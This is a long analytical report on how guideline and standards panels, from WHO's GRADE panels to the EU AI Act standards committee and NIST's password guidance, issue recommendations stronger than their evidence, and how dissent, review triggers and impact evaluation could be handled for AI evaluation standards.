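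Many panel members didn't believe in conditional recommendations. One said conditional advice "isn't worth the paper it is written on". Others expected health ministries with tight budgets to fund the strong recommendations and reject the rest, so patients would lose a treatment if the panel recommended it only conditionally. They may well be right, but if every panel acts on this prediction, ministries can no longer use the "strong" label to tell which programmes to protect when money runs short.

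Panels also faced political pressure. Interviewees described superiors who worried about how ministries would carry out the advice and pushed panels to make firm recommendations. One interviewee recalled a journalist who refused to write about weak recommendations for fear of looking ignorant.

Panels were also reluctant to sound doubtful about established treatments. Doctors who had used a treatment for 15 or 20 years would want to know why the recommendation for it had suddenly become conditional. Some members wanted proof that an old practice didn't work before they would weaken the advice, which reverses the burden of proof and protects useless practices as well as good ones.

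The most interesting reason was that panel members were confident in a treatment even though they had rated the evidence as low. Sometimes the evidence was better than they had rated it. One panel strongly recommended isoniazid, a preventive drug, for children with HIV who lived with someone who had tuberculosis. It rated the evidence as low because no trials in children were directly applicable. Alexander's team thought that trials in adults justified a moderate rating, and the interviewee agreed. In that case, the panel should have raised the rating and kept the recommendation.

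The interviews covered 16 discordant recommendations. The researchers judged that the panels had graded the evidence too harshly for seven of them, that two were good practice statements, and that the other seven should have been conditional. An evidence specialist who sees a strong recommendation with a low evidence grade should therefore check whether the grade is too low before concluding that the panel overreached.

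Other members argued that firm advice does no damage when the practice is nearly harmless. Despite weak evidence, one panel recommended massaging the uterus after childbirth to stop heavy bleeding, because the massage costs nothing and causes little discomfort. The argument is fair, but it needs some evidence of its own, because a cheap practice can still waste time or make people feel safer than they are.

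These interviews record what chairs thought, or remembered thinking, about decisions that researchers had already questioned. The team wanted to interview 36 people but found contact details for only 22, and none of the evidence staff for the 12 guidelines took part. Several of the researchers also had a stake in GRADE, and people without one might call some of the "misunderstandings" disagreements.

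### What the evidence specialists saw

In *Senior GRADE methodologists encounter challenges as part of WHO guideline development panels*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2016) then interviewed five specialists who had each served on at least two WHO panels. The specialists agreed with much of what the chairs had said but put more weight on conflicts of interest.

Some conflicts of interest were financial, such as close relations between a WHO office and an industry, and others were political. One specialist said that officials invite experts who will go along with the recommendation the officials want, and that the experts comply because they want to be invited again. A disclosure form that covers only shareholdings would not detect this. The specialists also complained that meetings were too short for careful work.

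Several specialists had met open resistance. One felt like a police officer, constantly checking what the panel wrote. Even after a panel had accepted a conditional recommendation, members would try to reword it as a strong one in flow charts, presentations and other supporting material. The specialists were often unsure of their authority as co-chairs, and one described feeling lonely while "trying to fight for making good sense of the evidence".

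Some panel members in the thesis also complained, saying they felt alienated when a specialist didn't consider their background. One had noticed that people who knew GRADE dominated discussions while others sat quietly, confused by the jargon. Another had seen eminent subject experts dominate. So specialists do sometimes prevail, and this may be because other members can't follow the argument.

One of the specialists suggested putting a good explanatory remark under each conditional recommendation, because members then accept it more willingly. An AI panel can easily do the same by adding a note under each "should" to explain who ought to follow it and why it isn't a "shall".

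### Tight agreement with and without the literature

An English experiment came closer than interviews and surveys can to showing what would have happened on a different panel. *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) describes 16 groups made up of 135 family doctors and 42 mental health professionals. The groups rated how appropriate four treatments, including antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy, were for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. They differed in whether they received a systematic review of the literature, whether they mixed the two professions or consisted only of family doctors, and whether they were told to assume realistic or ideal health budgets. Members rated each scenario alone, met with a facilitator, and rated it again.

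The groups' ratings matched the research evidence in only 51 per cent of 192 scenarios. They were more likely to match when the group had received the review, and also when the evidence agreed with what clinicians already believed. The assumed budget made no difference.

Yet none of these design choices noticeably changed how much members disagreed. Groups without the literature were wrong more often than groups with it but reached about as much agreement, so a reader could not have told from the level of agreement alone which groups had read the studies.

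Mixing the professions didn't help either, as groups of family doctors alone matched the evidence more often than mixed groups did. This is only one experiment, on treatments about which doctors hold strong views, and the participants knew they weren't writing a real guideline. But it fits other evidence that people's judgments vary with their professional role. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) found that people who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than people who don't. It also found that people whose own work would be measured against performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review done to advise the WHO, also concludes that clinical experts favour procedures from their own specialty.

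Both tendencies would probably add to the conflicts of interest that testing companies and developers already have over the elicitation clause. Hutchings and Raine still prefer groups from several specialties, because such groups take account of more opinions. The English experiment suggests that these groups should also get a literature review before they vote.

### Software standards, and what carries over to AI

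Software engineers raised the same worry about their own standards three decades ago. Pfleeger et al. (1994), in *Evaluating Software Engineering Standards*, counted more than 250 standards and suggested that these might have codified practices whose effectiveness nobody had rigorously shown. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, looked for evidence that any existing standard improved software at a reasonable cost, and found none. They were more concerned that most standards were too vague for anyone to test whether they did. Their main example, IEC 1508, became IEC 61508, the safety standard whose grades for engineering techniques rest largely on judgement.

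*Science and Substance* (Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass, 1994) explains how an untested method gets into a standard. A researcher describes a new idea, works out on paper why it ought to help, and recommends it. Other researchers reason the same way and reach the same conclusion. Eventually a consensus forms, though nobody has run an experiment.

Their main example was formal methods, the mathematical techniques that IEC 61508 recommends for its more critical systems. An interim British defence standard had made them mandatory for safety-critical software. The best-known success was an IBM project whose participants estimated that they had cut costs by 9 per cent and product failures by 60 per cent, but the published results never included the data behind those figures. In one experiment, formal notation often led to more defects.

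The same article shows that software practices can be tested. Code inspections became standard after several experiments found them the cheapest and most effective way to find faults. The article also shows the danger of relying on one study. An early experiment found that flowcharts were no better than pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) at helping programmers understand documentation, and textbooks largely dropped flowcharts. Years later, a better-designed experiment found that flowcharts were clearly better.

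More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Graydon and Holloway of NASA write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether its standards "work", or even what that would mean. In computer security, Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, found no authority that collects evidence on protective measures and ranks them. But the evidence can exist before any panel has assembled it. When Woods and Seymour gathered the studies themselves, limiting the parts of a network that attackers can reach and installing software updates quickly consistently ranked highest.

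The medical percentages can't be applied to AI because they depend on panels grading their evidence, and the panels behind the AI documents described earlier mostly don't. ISO standards are also consensus documents by definition, so there is no evidence-based group among them for comparison. And many AI provisions only call for evaluators to write something down, which makes them more like good practice statements than recommendations about drugs.

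The causes carry over to AI much better. Fear of being ignored may be more reasonable in AI, because a company can skip every "should" in an ISO standard and still claim to conform. A member who thinks elicitation matters therefore has a good reason to insist on "shall", whatever the studies show. Experienced evaluators also follow the route that Fenton and colleagues describe. They reason from their own tests that elicitation must prevent wrong reports, and they find that their colleagues agree. Respect for old habits should matter less, since few AI practices are old, though companies will want to keep any internal policies they already have.

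An auditor could measure the problem directly by drawing 200 "shall" provisions at random from several AI standards, setting aside the good practice statements, and having two people independently grade the evidence for the rest. If 100 provisions remained and half had weak evidence, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, or somewhat wider because provisions in the same standard tend to resemble each other. The grading would be slow, but panels would learn more about their own habits from the first reliable result than from another round of medical studies.

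### Signs that a recommendation outruns its evidence

A reader of a single standard can't run an audit but can look for warning signs. It helps to ask first whether an informed person could reasonably choose otherwise. Almost nobody would object to "the evaluator shall record the computing budget", so a missing citation there means very little. For provisions that cost more or could do harm, these are worth checking:

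- The document gives a level of agreement where a rating of the evidence should be. Groups that haven't read the literature can agree just as closely as groups that have.
- The studies it cites measure something easier than the outcome that matters, such as test scores in place of wrong reports.
- The citations lead to other guidelines, and those lead back to each other.
- The stated reasons would support almost any practice. "Widely used", "unlikely to do harm" and "urgently needed" all fit elicitation, but they would fit a useless test just as well.
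- Nobody has named the alternative. A panel that recommends elicitation without saying whether it means instead of default settings, or instead of a more careful wording of the report, hasn't finished the comparison.
- The summary, checklist or slides use firmer words than the provision itself.
- Most of the people who voted perform the practice or sell it.
- Every provision has the same strength, although the evidence for them plainly differs.

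The original elicitation clause would show several of these signs if a panel published it as "adopted by consensus" and cited only studies of benchmark scores. The later version for published weights is just as firm, and its evidence has the same very low rating. But it includes the rating and the reason for the requirement, so a reader who disagrees knows what to dispute.

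## Writing standards to a deadline

Checking a draft for these signs takes time, and the committee writing Europe's AI standards has been behind schedule since April 2025. To help the committee catch up, CEN and CENELEC changed how it drafts and approves standards, although some of its members objected.

### How the European standards fell behind

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was published in the Official Journal, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support it. They missed the April 2025 deadline for adopting the standards. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. But in September 2025 the secretariat of JTC 21 was already telling governments to expect the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to its slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards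 in support of AI Act* (2025).

The secretariat blamed the delay on the complexity of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. A smaller group may well finish sooner if the delay comes from disagreement among members. But when nobody knows how to measure bias well enough to set a requirement, the group would have to guess at one to finish sooner.

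Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, interviewed members of JTC 21 about how they worked. Like Roberts and Ziosi, she found that civil society experts were short of time, while experts from large companies tended to work in teams. The Act's emphasis on fundamental rights confused the technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver good standards on time. Gornet concludes that standards bodies avoid risk by keeping their provisions general. She fears that the trustworthiness framework, which she regards as the main standard for the Act, will largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

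A deadline makes this vagueness more tempting. A committee can quickly agree that "the provider shall ensure appropriate accuracy", and it needs no study to support the rule, because nobody can say what would break it. Gornet would rather have standards for particular uses of AI, which could contain specific requirements, but committees would then have to write more standards and find evidence for each.

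### The October 2025 shortcut

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later, the boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. They also agreed that if countries approved a draft at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a separate final vote.

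In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two organisations call the package exceptional and temporary. They wanted the standards available by the end of 2026, but said every draft would still go to the working groups and then to an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders.

Several committee members were not persuaded. According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's note for clients, critics said that a smaller group of drafters and shortened steps would weaken the "core principle of consensus". Some drafters thought the process was likely to seriously harm standardisation. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which members found it hardest to agree. The committee's chair responded with a plan to carry out the decision while taking the concerns into account.

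The trade unions were more restrained in public. In their newsletter, they reported the experts' concerns without endorsing them. ETUC's account of the November plenary, published as CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, mentions the Commission's urgency about the "long-overdue" standards but raises no objection. Yet without a final vote, the unions lose one of their two opportunities to comment. Organisations that represent workers, consumers and small businesses have no vote, but they can comment both at the enquiry and during the final vote, as CEN-CENELEC (2026) told committee officers in January.

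### Weaker consensus or weaker evidence?

The members complained that too few people would write the text and that the others would have too little chance to change it. This complaint was about consensus, which is separate from whether anyone had tested the practices in the drafts. Five people who have read the studies might write a better provision in a month than two hundred experts who spend a year agreeing on a measure of bias that nobody has checked.

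The small drafting group could have improved the use of evidence if the boards had put an evidence specialist on it, but the boards asked only for experts who were already active. Judging by Gornet's interviews, those experts are more likely to be people whose employers pay for their time.

Skipping the final vote probably does little to weaken the evidence behind a standard, because the committee can hardly change the text by then. But under the same decision, if CEN and CENELEC skipped the vote, they would also leave the enquiry comments for the next version, which could do more harm. JTC 21's drafts are confidential while the committee works on them, so the enquiry is most outside researchers' first chance to point out a study that the drafters missed.

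Suppose the elicitation clause went to enquiry requiring evaluators to use ten times the default computing budget. A researcher might reply that evaluators who already use large budgets gain almost nothing from more, as McFadyen and colleagues found on two benchmarks. The committee would have good reason to narrow the requirement before publication, which might take two months, but it would publish the original and fix it later. If 50 evaluators who already use large budgets each ran 20 tests a year at $3,550 a test, roughly the cost of AISI's cyber runs, they would spend $7.1 million over two years for very little benefit.

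### What happened to the drafts

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to finish. It covers how a provider of high-risk AI assigns responsibility, documents a system's life cycle, monitors the system after release and reports serious incidents. The working group agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry closed on 22 January 2026.

CEN and CENELEC don't seem to have used the shortcut for it. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June, 20 weeks after the enquiry. The enquiry draft was for organisations that provide AI systems, while the later text is primarily for providers of high-risk systems. The committee therefore seems to have revised the text before the vote instead of leaving every comment for the next version.

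CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July. They announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything," but according to Digital Policy Alert, companies couldn't rely on it for a presumption of compliance until the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October.

EN 18286 was probably the easiest of the requested standards to write with thin evidence, because it deals mostly with procedures and records. A standard on accuracy or bias has to specify what companies should measure, so it matters much more whether the measure works.

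The risk management draft, prEN 18228, has taken longer. In December 2025 ETUC reported that the working group was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. To save time, the group had set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, lists a comment period for the draft from 10 May to 9 July 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists one in Germany from 11 September to 11 November. DIN had withdrawn an earlier, English-only edition, perhaps just because the translation was ready.

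The Commission, which has promised to check every requested draft before its enquiry, found in late 2025 that the cybersecurity draft needed a series of improvements before it could support the Act. The drafters rewrote it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, it went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, with publication planned for January 2027. So this standard will miss the end-of-2026 target even if there are no further delays, and the risk management standard almost certainly will too.

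Legislators have since removed much of the time pressure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until standards and other support were ready. The amendment became law in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. It also notes that missing standards and guidance had made the original date unrealistic for many businesses.

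This supports both sides of the argument over the shortcut. Late standards helped postpone legal protection for job applicants and others by 16 months, so speed had some value. But the postponement also gave JTC 21 time to deal with comments properly.

CEN and CENELEC are keeping a version of the shortcut anyway, and extending it to other subjects. Their *Improving the EN Development Process* describes changes that will make direct publication after a successful enquiry the default in early 2027. The committee must first consider all the comments, which is an improvement on the 2025 plan. If it gives no instructions within six weeks, the standard is published. If it agrees on technical changes, countries vote again. A committee that finds an important study among the comments will therefore have to act quickly, and will face another vote if the study leads to a technical change.

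### Who is writing the American standards?

Six American companies have much less time. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, Reuters reports. They agreed to this date on 3 December, which left them 59 days. The commitment follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement they signed with President Trump in September.

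The six companies are writing the standards themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes their promise to "meet regularly to establish standards". The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no detailed technical standards for the auditor to apply. The White House has not announced a drafting committee, a comment period or a voting rule. It is also unclear whether the companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own.

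In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of national security agreements examines the accord's verbs. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls and audits, which makes these safeguards a recommendation in ISO's vocabulary. They use "will" only for their promise to meet and set standards. The dates agreed in December are firmer.

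Standards written this way could still rest on good evidence, since the companies know more than anyone about how often their own monitoring fails. But outsiders have no formal way to point out a missing study, and nobody has to answer them if they do. A government task force is preparing a report on AI's risks and opportunities, but it is due around the start of February, too late for the first version. Crowell & Moring also see an antitrust risk in the meetings, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

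With so little time, each company would do best to start by logging what its controls caught, what they missed and how it found out. The logs would help the companies write a better second version.

### NIST's slower route

NIST's Zero Drafts pilot, begun in March 2025, starts from topics that have what NIST calls a "science-backed body of work". NIST publishes a concept paper on each topic before writing a draft. Suggestions go into the public record, so the committee that takes over the draft can see who objected and why.

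NIST released the pilot's first full draft, on documentation for models and datasets, in July 2026 and accepted comments until 16 September. The pilot's other draft, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline. If a body like ISO then takes its usual 18 to 36 months, a standard based on the documentation draft probably won't appear before 2028.

The testing draft will contain a general framework but no specific methods, so it wouldn't settle the elicitation clause. Omitting methods is a sensible way to avoid bad requirements, but someone else will have to make the hardest decisions.

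### How WHO writes a guideline in three months

WHO advises its panels to take 6 to 24 months over an ordinary guideline but only 1 to 3 months in an emergency. *Development of rapid guidelines* (Florez, Morgan and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with ten WHO staff in 2013 about where they would save time. Most wanted to keep the systematic review of the evidence, although four called gathering and combining studies the slowest step. Some preferred to narrow the search, for example by covering only studies in English or leaving out reports not published in a journal.

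The staff also saw other ways to save time. WHO had developed its avian flu guideline in three months but took almost five months to publish it. Three of the staff suggested choosing the panel and framing the questions faster, and one suggested limiting the approval period to 48 hours. Three proposed issuing interim advice within a week, if needed, while the panel worked on the full guideline.

They disagreed about the more drastic suggestions. Two would allow a panel to skip outside peer review, but another insisted on keeping it. Two thought very urgent guidelines could rely on experts without a systematic review. One wanted to leave out the evidence specialists because they slowed and complicated the process. Leaving them out would save time, but it would also remove the people most likely to notice that a recommendation has no supporting evidence.

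The study reports the opinions of ten people, only five of whom had formal training in research methods, and it didn't compare guidelines made with and without each step. The ten rated reasons for writing a rapid guideline on a scale from 1 to 7, and the median score was 7 for an emerging epidemic but only 3 for diagnostic tests. A capability evaluation is usually more like a diagnostic test than an epidemic, so an AI panel should ask whether its deadline can move before it decides which steps to drop.

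### What a hurried AI panel can cut

If the deadline can't move, some savings cost the evidence much less than others:

| Step | How to save time | Likely cost to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Editing, translation and approval | Do them in parallel and set short limits | Almost none |
| Scope | Postpone provisions that the panel can't review in time | None for the provisions that remain |
| Drafting | Use a small group that includes an evidence specialist | Little, and it may help |
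| Final vote | Skip it if countries approved the draft and nobody has changed it | Little, though it may weaken consensus |
| Literature search | Limit it to the main question and the critical outcomes | Moderate, because the panel may miss studies |
| Outside comments | Shorten the comment period | Moderate, because fewer researchers will respond |
| Answers to comments about evidence | Leave them for the next version | High |
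| Grading the evidence | Skip it | High |

A panel with 12 weeks for the elicitation clause could spend the first four finding and grading studies, since few bear directly on it. A small group could draft the text in the fifth week. The panel could then allow four weeks for outside comments, while a few evaluators tested the draft. That would leave three weeks to answer the comments and revise the text. By contrast, the enquiry on EN 18286 alone took about 12 weeks.

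The panel couldn't run the missing trial in that time, so it should issue the advice on elicitation as provisional.

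## Recording dissent and revising when evidence arrives

A panel that calls its advice provisional has to tell the next committee what evidence it was waiting for. Otherwise the advice tends to stay unchanged, because the members who knew its weaknesses leave and users build their routines around it.

### What to leave on record

For a provision that costs something or could do harm, five entries would usually be enough. For the recommendation that evaluators with small budgets should carry out elicitation, they might read:

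| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Certainty of the evidence | Very low that it reduces wrong reports; moderate that it raises scores on some tests |
| Grounds for the strength | A missed danger could be severe, but informed evaluators may choose differently |
| Vote | Seven for "should", one for "shall", one abstention |
| Unanswered objection | Nobody has measured how many false alarms elicitation causes |
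| What would change it | A randomised trial that counts wrong reports and false alarms |

Users of a standard need the evidence and grounds for each clause beside it. The other entries in the record mainly help critics and the committee that revises the text. If a member who abstained was the panel's only evidence specialist, the panel should record that too.

Standards bodies already record many objections and the replies to them, but mostly for their own members. Someone who buys a finished ISO or IEEE standard normally sees neither. The European Commission has defended the secrecy of JTC 21's drafts and minutes on commercial grounds.

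Two better arguments for confidentiality are that members can change their minds more easily in private, and that a developer may be willing to describe a failed test only if its competitors' customers won't read about it. But these arguments apply only to the discussion. Once a committee has approved a text, it can publish its reasons and the objections it couldn't answer, without revealing who said what.

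NIST planned not to publish the feedback on AI 800-2, its guidance on AI evaluation, but it has been more open about its guidelines on passwords and other ways of logging in. Anyone can read individual comments on the login guidelines on its website, including one in which Singh warns that forcing people to change strong passwords every few months can weaken security. NIST also keeps an old draft, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), online with its withdrawal date and the name of the document that replaced it.

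### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The International AI Safety Report summarises research and recommends no policies, so its contributors have no requirements to vote on, but they still have to agree on what the evidence supports. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, seeks consensus with an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. If they cannot agree, he decides. Panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

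The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, includes two notes from one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, on a page headed "Differing views". Seoighe thought the report's tone was too negative. He feared that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice. He also wanted future editions to cover the effects of AI on education and democracy, and the use of human rights assessments before developers build and deploy a system.

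Because the notes are public, readers can check whether later editions addressed them. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns such as human rights and fairness largely to other assessments. On human rights, at least, the report has moved further from what Seoighe asked for.

Neither full edition lists a "Differing views" section in its contents. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) acknowledged that the 96 contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 edition, which has more than 100 contributors, mentions only that they "differ on some points". These larger groups seem unlikely to have agreed more than the 75 experts behind the interim edition. Perhaps reviewers settled for changes to the text, or found a formal note too much trouble.

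Both editions describe disagreements among experts at large. The 2026 edition reports that some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others expect much lower employment and wages. This tells a policymaker more than a list of dissenting contributors would, because it sets out the competing positions. But it doesn't show how many contributors hold each view, or which findings they barely agreed on.

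Only members of the advisory panel are entitled to have their dissent noted. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who have disagreed in print about how much evidence AI policy needs, were both in the writing group for all three editions. Under the procedure, writers have no separate way to record an objection.

The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence carries a disclaimer that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. This protects the members, but it applies equally to the best-supported sentence and the weakest, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

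### Does published dissent weaken a document?

People who dislike a rule will quote any dissent from it. A company that wants to skip elicitation could cite one objector and ignore eight supporters. Members may also compromise less if they know they can attach a dissenting note. Some standards, such as the shape of a plug, exist mainly so that everyone does the same thing, and a note in favour of another option helps nobody once the committee has chosen.

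These are good reasons to limit what a dissent may contain, but weaker reasons to hide it when the evidence is thin, because users who can't see the dissent may treat a guess as settled knowledge. If the elicitation clause turns out to be useless and evaluators learn that the panel's evidence specialist had objected all along, they will have less reason to trust the panel's next consensus. It is hard to measure how much a dissent weakens a document's authority, since documents with and without one differ in many other ways.

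A panel could let any member publish a dissent of up to 200 words, provided the member names the provision, explains what evidence is missing and states what result would settle the matter. The majority could reply at the same length. A member who objects to the cost could also use the procedure, but would have to state that reason so that nobody mistakes the objection for doubt about the studies.

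The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting a separate advisory council modify the UN panel's annual report, partly to win political support. The council could add footnotes of dissent, and it could rewrite passages if two-thirds approved each amendment. Footnotes are the better idea because they keep the scientists' wording visible, whereas an amendment replaces it.

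### NIST's password rules

NIST's password rules show that recording doubts isn't enough if nobody has the job of acting on them. On 30 June 2004, Burr, Dodson and Polk (2004), in *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, gave US federal agencies technical guidance on checking who is logging in. (Press accounts often date it to 2003.)

An appendix in the 2006 text of NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* deals with how hard passwords are to guess. The calculation is easy if a computer picks the characters at random. A password of l characters from an alphabet of b characters has an entropy, in bits, of

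H = log₂(bˡ).

A password of eight random characters from the 94 on a keyboard has about 52 bits of entropy, or 6 million billion possibilities. But people don't choose passwords at random, and NIST had little data on what they do choose because system administrators were reluctant to share it. So NIST started from experiments that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951, in which people guessed the next letter of an English text.

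On that basis, NIST credited a password chosen by the user with 4 bits for the first character and 2 for each of the next seven, or 18 bits for eight characters. It added 6 bits if the system required capitals and symbols, which implies 64 times as many guesses. NIST told readers to treat these estimates as "a very rough rule of thumb". It also predicted that people would put the capital at the start and the symbol at the end, and that they would write down passwords they couldn't remember and stick them to their monitors.

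The guideline also gave agencies a reason to require regular password changes. It capped an attacker's chance of guessing a particular user's password over the password's lifetime at 1 in 1,024 or 1 in 16,384, depending on the level of security, and a shorter lifetime allows fewer guesses. Organisations far beyond the federal government came to require mixed characters and a new password every few months, though most of their users probably never saw the appendix.

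The missing data became available in 2009, when a hacker stole about 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and the passwords ended up online. The following year, Matt Weir and colleagues tested NIST's estimates on leaked passwords and found that the estimates were a poor guide to how well passwords resist real attacks.

Also in 2010, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter of the University of North Carolina studied old passwords from about 10,000 closed accounts, whose owners had to change their passwords every three months. For 17 per cent of the accounts they analysed, knowing an earlier password let them guess the next one in fewer than five attempts. With a copy of the scrambled password file, they could find the current password within three seconds for 41 per cent. Many people make only a small change, such as CaptainDNS's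 example of turning "Password1" into "Password2".

These studies show that forced changes protect people much less than the simple arithmetic suggests, and they are certain to be a nuisance. The studies don't prove that forced changes make accounts less safe.

NIST changed its advice in two steps:

| Practice | June 2017 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a mix of character types | should not | shall not |
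| Requiring periodic changes | should not | shall not |
| Forcing a change after evidence of compromise | shall | shall |

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2017) cited Weir's study. That August, Bill Burr, who led the writing of the 2004 guideline, told *The Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of what he had done. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) raised the minimum length to 15 characters for passwords used without a second check. One idea that survived from the 2004 guideline was to test each new password against a list of common ones.

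NIST took 13 years to advise against its own rules, seven of them after the main studies came out. NIST says the latest revision alone took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. By then the studies were 15 years old, so new evidence probably doesn't explain why NIST replaced "should not" with a firmer verb. More likely, too many organisations had ignored the earlier wording. The ban is still defensible, because GRADE allows strong advice against a practice whose benefit is uncertain and whose burden is clear.

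Burr and his co-authors knew exactly what data they lacked. If they had also written "review these rules as soon as anyone obtains a million real passwords", the RockYou theft could have prompted a review within weeks.

### Review cycles, triggers and expiry dates

ISO normally reviews an International Standard within five years and a Technical Specification within three. Countries vote to confirm, revise or withdraw the document, and ISO has long asked whether at least five countries use it. Use is easier to establish than benefit, but a practice can be common for years without good evidence that it helps, as forced password changes were. Approval of an American National Standard expires if nobody revises or reaffirms the standard within ten years, and IEEE makes its standards inactive on a similar schedule.

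Five years is far too long to wait before reviewing the elicitation clause. In the earlier hypothetical case, the clause was worthwhile if a missed capability cost more than about 17 times as much as a round of elicitation. Suppose newer models need less elicitation and the share of wrong reports halves every year. The threshold then doubles every year, reaching about 530 after five years. The clause might have stopped being worthwhile long before the first scheduled review.

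An early-review trigger is an event that starts a review ahead of schedule. The writers finished the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3, before the report came out in January. Bengio added a note telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed the risks. In October 2025, the team published a "First Key Update" instead of waiting for the next annual edition. A standards committee can't change a "shall" requirement that quickly, but it could publish a notice that a provision is under review and explain why.

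A trigger works only if someone watches for it, so the panel could ask an evidence specialist to search for new studies every six months. The panel should also define each trigger narrowly enough that opponents of a rule can't demand a review every month. For elicitation, suitable triggers would be a study that counts wrong reports, or tests on two successive generations of models in which larger budgets hardly raise the scores.

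An expiry date works even if nobody is watching for new evidence. It suits figures that will date quickly, such as "two scaffolds" and "ten times the default computing budget". These could lapse after a year unless the panel renews them. ISO is too slow to renew them every year, so they belong in a separate document that a faster body can update. The instruction "Record the computing budget" needs no expiry date, because it will probably be just as useful in ten years.

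A busy committee could let a good rule lapse. If the rule is part of a harmonised standard, companies could also lose an easy way to show that they comply with the law. For the clause on published weights, the panel could let the figures expire but keep the duty to carry out elicitation. Until the panel agreed on new figures, evaluators would choose their own budget and justify it.

### Measuring whether a standard works

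A review is of little use if nobody has collected data on the standard's effects. Lane (2024), in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, quotes NIST's finding that most standards bodies don't track the impact of their standards after completing them. Lane proposes an approach borrowed from the evaluation of social programmes, in which a standards body sets out, before it starts, how its work is supposed to lead to the result it wants. NIST, which commissioned the proposal, published a revised version in January 2026, but nobody has yet applied the approach to a standard.

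For the elicitation clause, the steps might look like this:

| Step | For the elicitation clause | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Members' time and existing studies | Hours spent; the table of evidence |
| Activities | Drafting, trial use and voting | The decision record |
| Output | The published clause | Its text and date |
| Outcomes | Evaluators carry out elicitation and issue fewer wrong reports | Published evaluations; repeat tests of a random sample |
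| Goal | Developers make better decisions about safeguards | Release decisions before and after |

The standards body controls everything up to publication, but after that the result depends on who adopts the standard. Lane suggests tracking purchases, downloads and citations, surveying possible users, and checking whether published documents follow the standard's instructions. For elicitation, checking the documents is the best of these methods, because an evaluator can download a standard and ignore it.

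The evaluation also needs a comparison group to show what would have happened without the standard. The group might follow no standard, or a different one. Ideally, researchers start collecting data before the standard is published. That should be possible for many AI standards, because companies often use the technology before a standard exists.

Suppose an independent team takes a random sample of reports that a model lacks a capability, and repeats the tests with a much larger budget. Among evaluators who adopted the clause, 12 in 100 reports were wrong before publication and 6 in 100 a year later. Among those who didn't adopt it, the rate also fell, from 11 to 8, because newer models were easier to test. The adopters would probably have improved by the same 3 points without the clause, from 12 to 9, so the clause accounts only for the fall from 9 to 6, a reduction of a third rather than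 a half.

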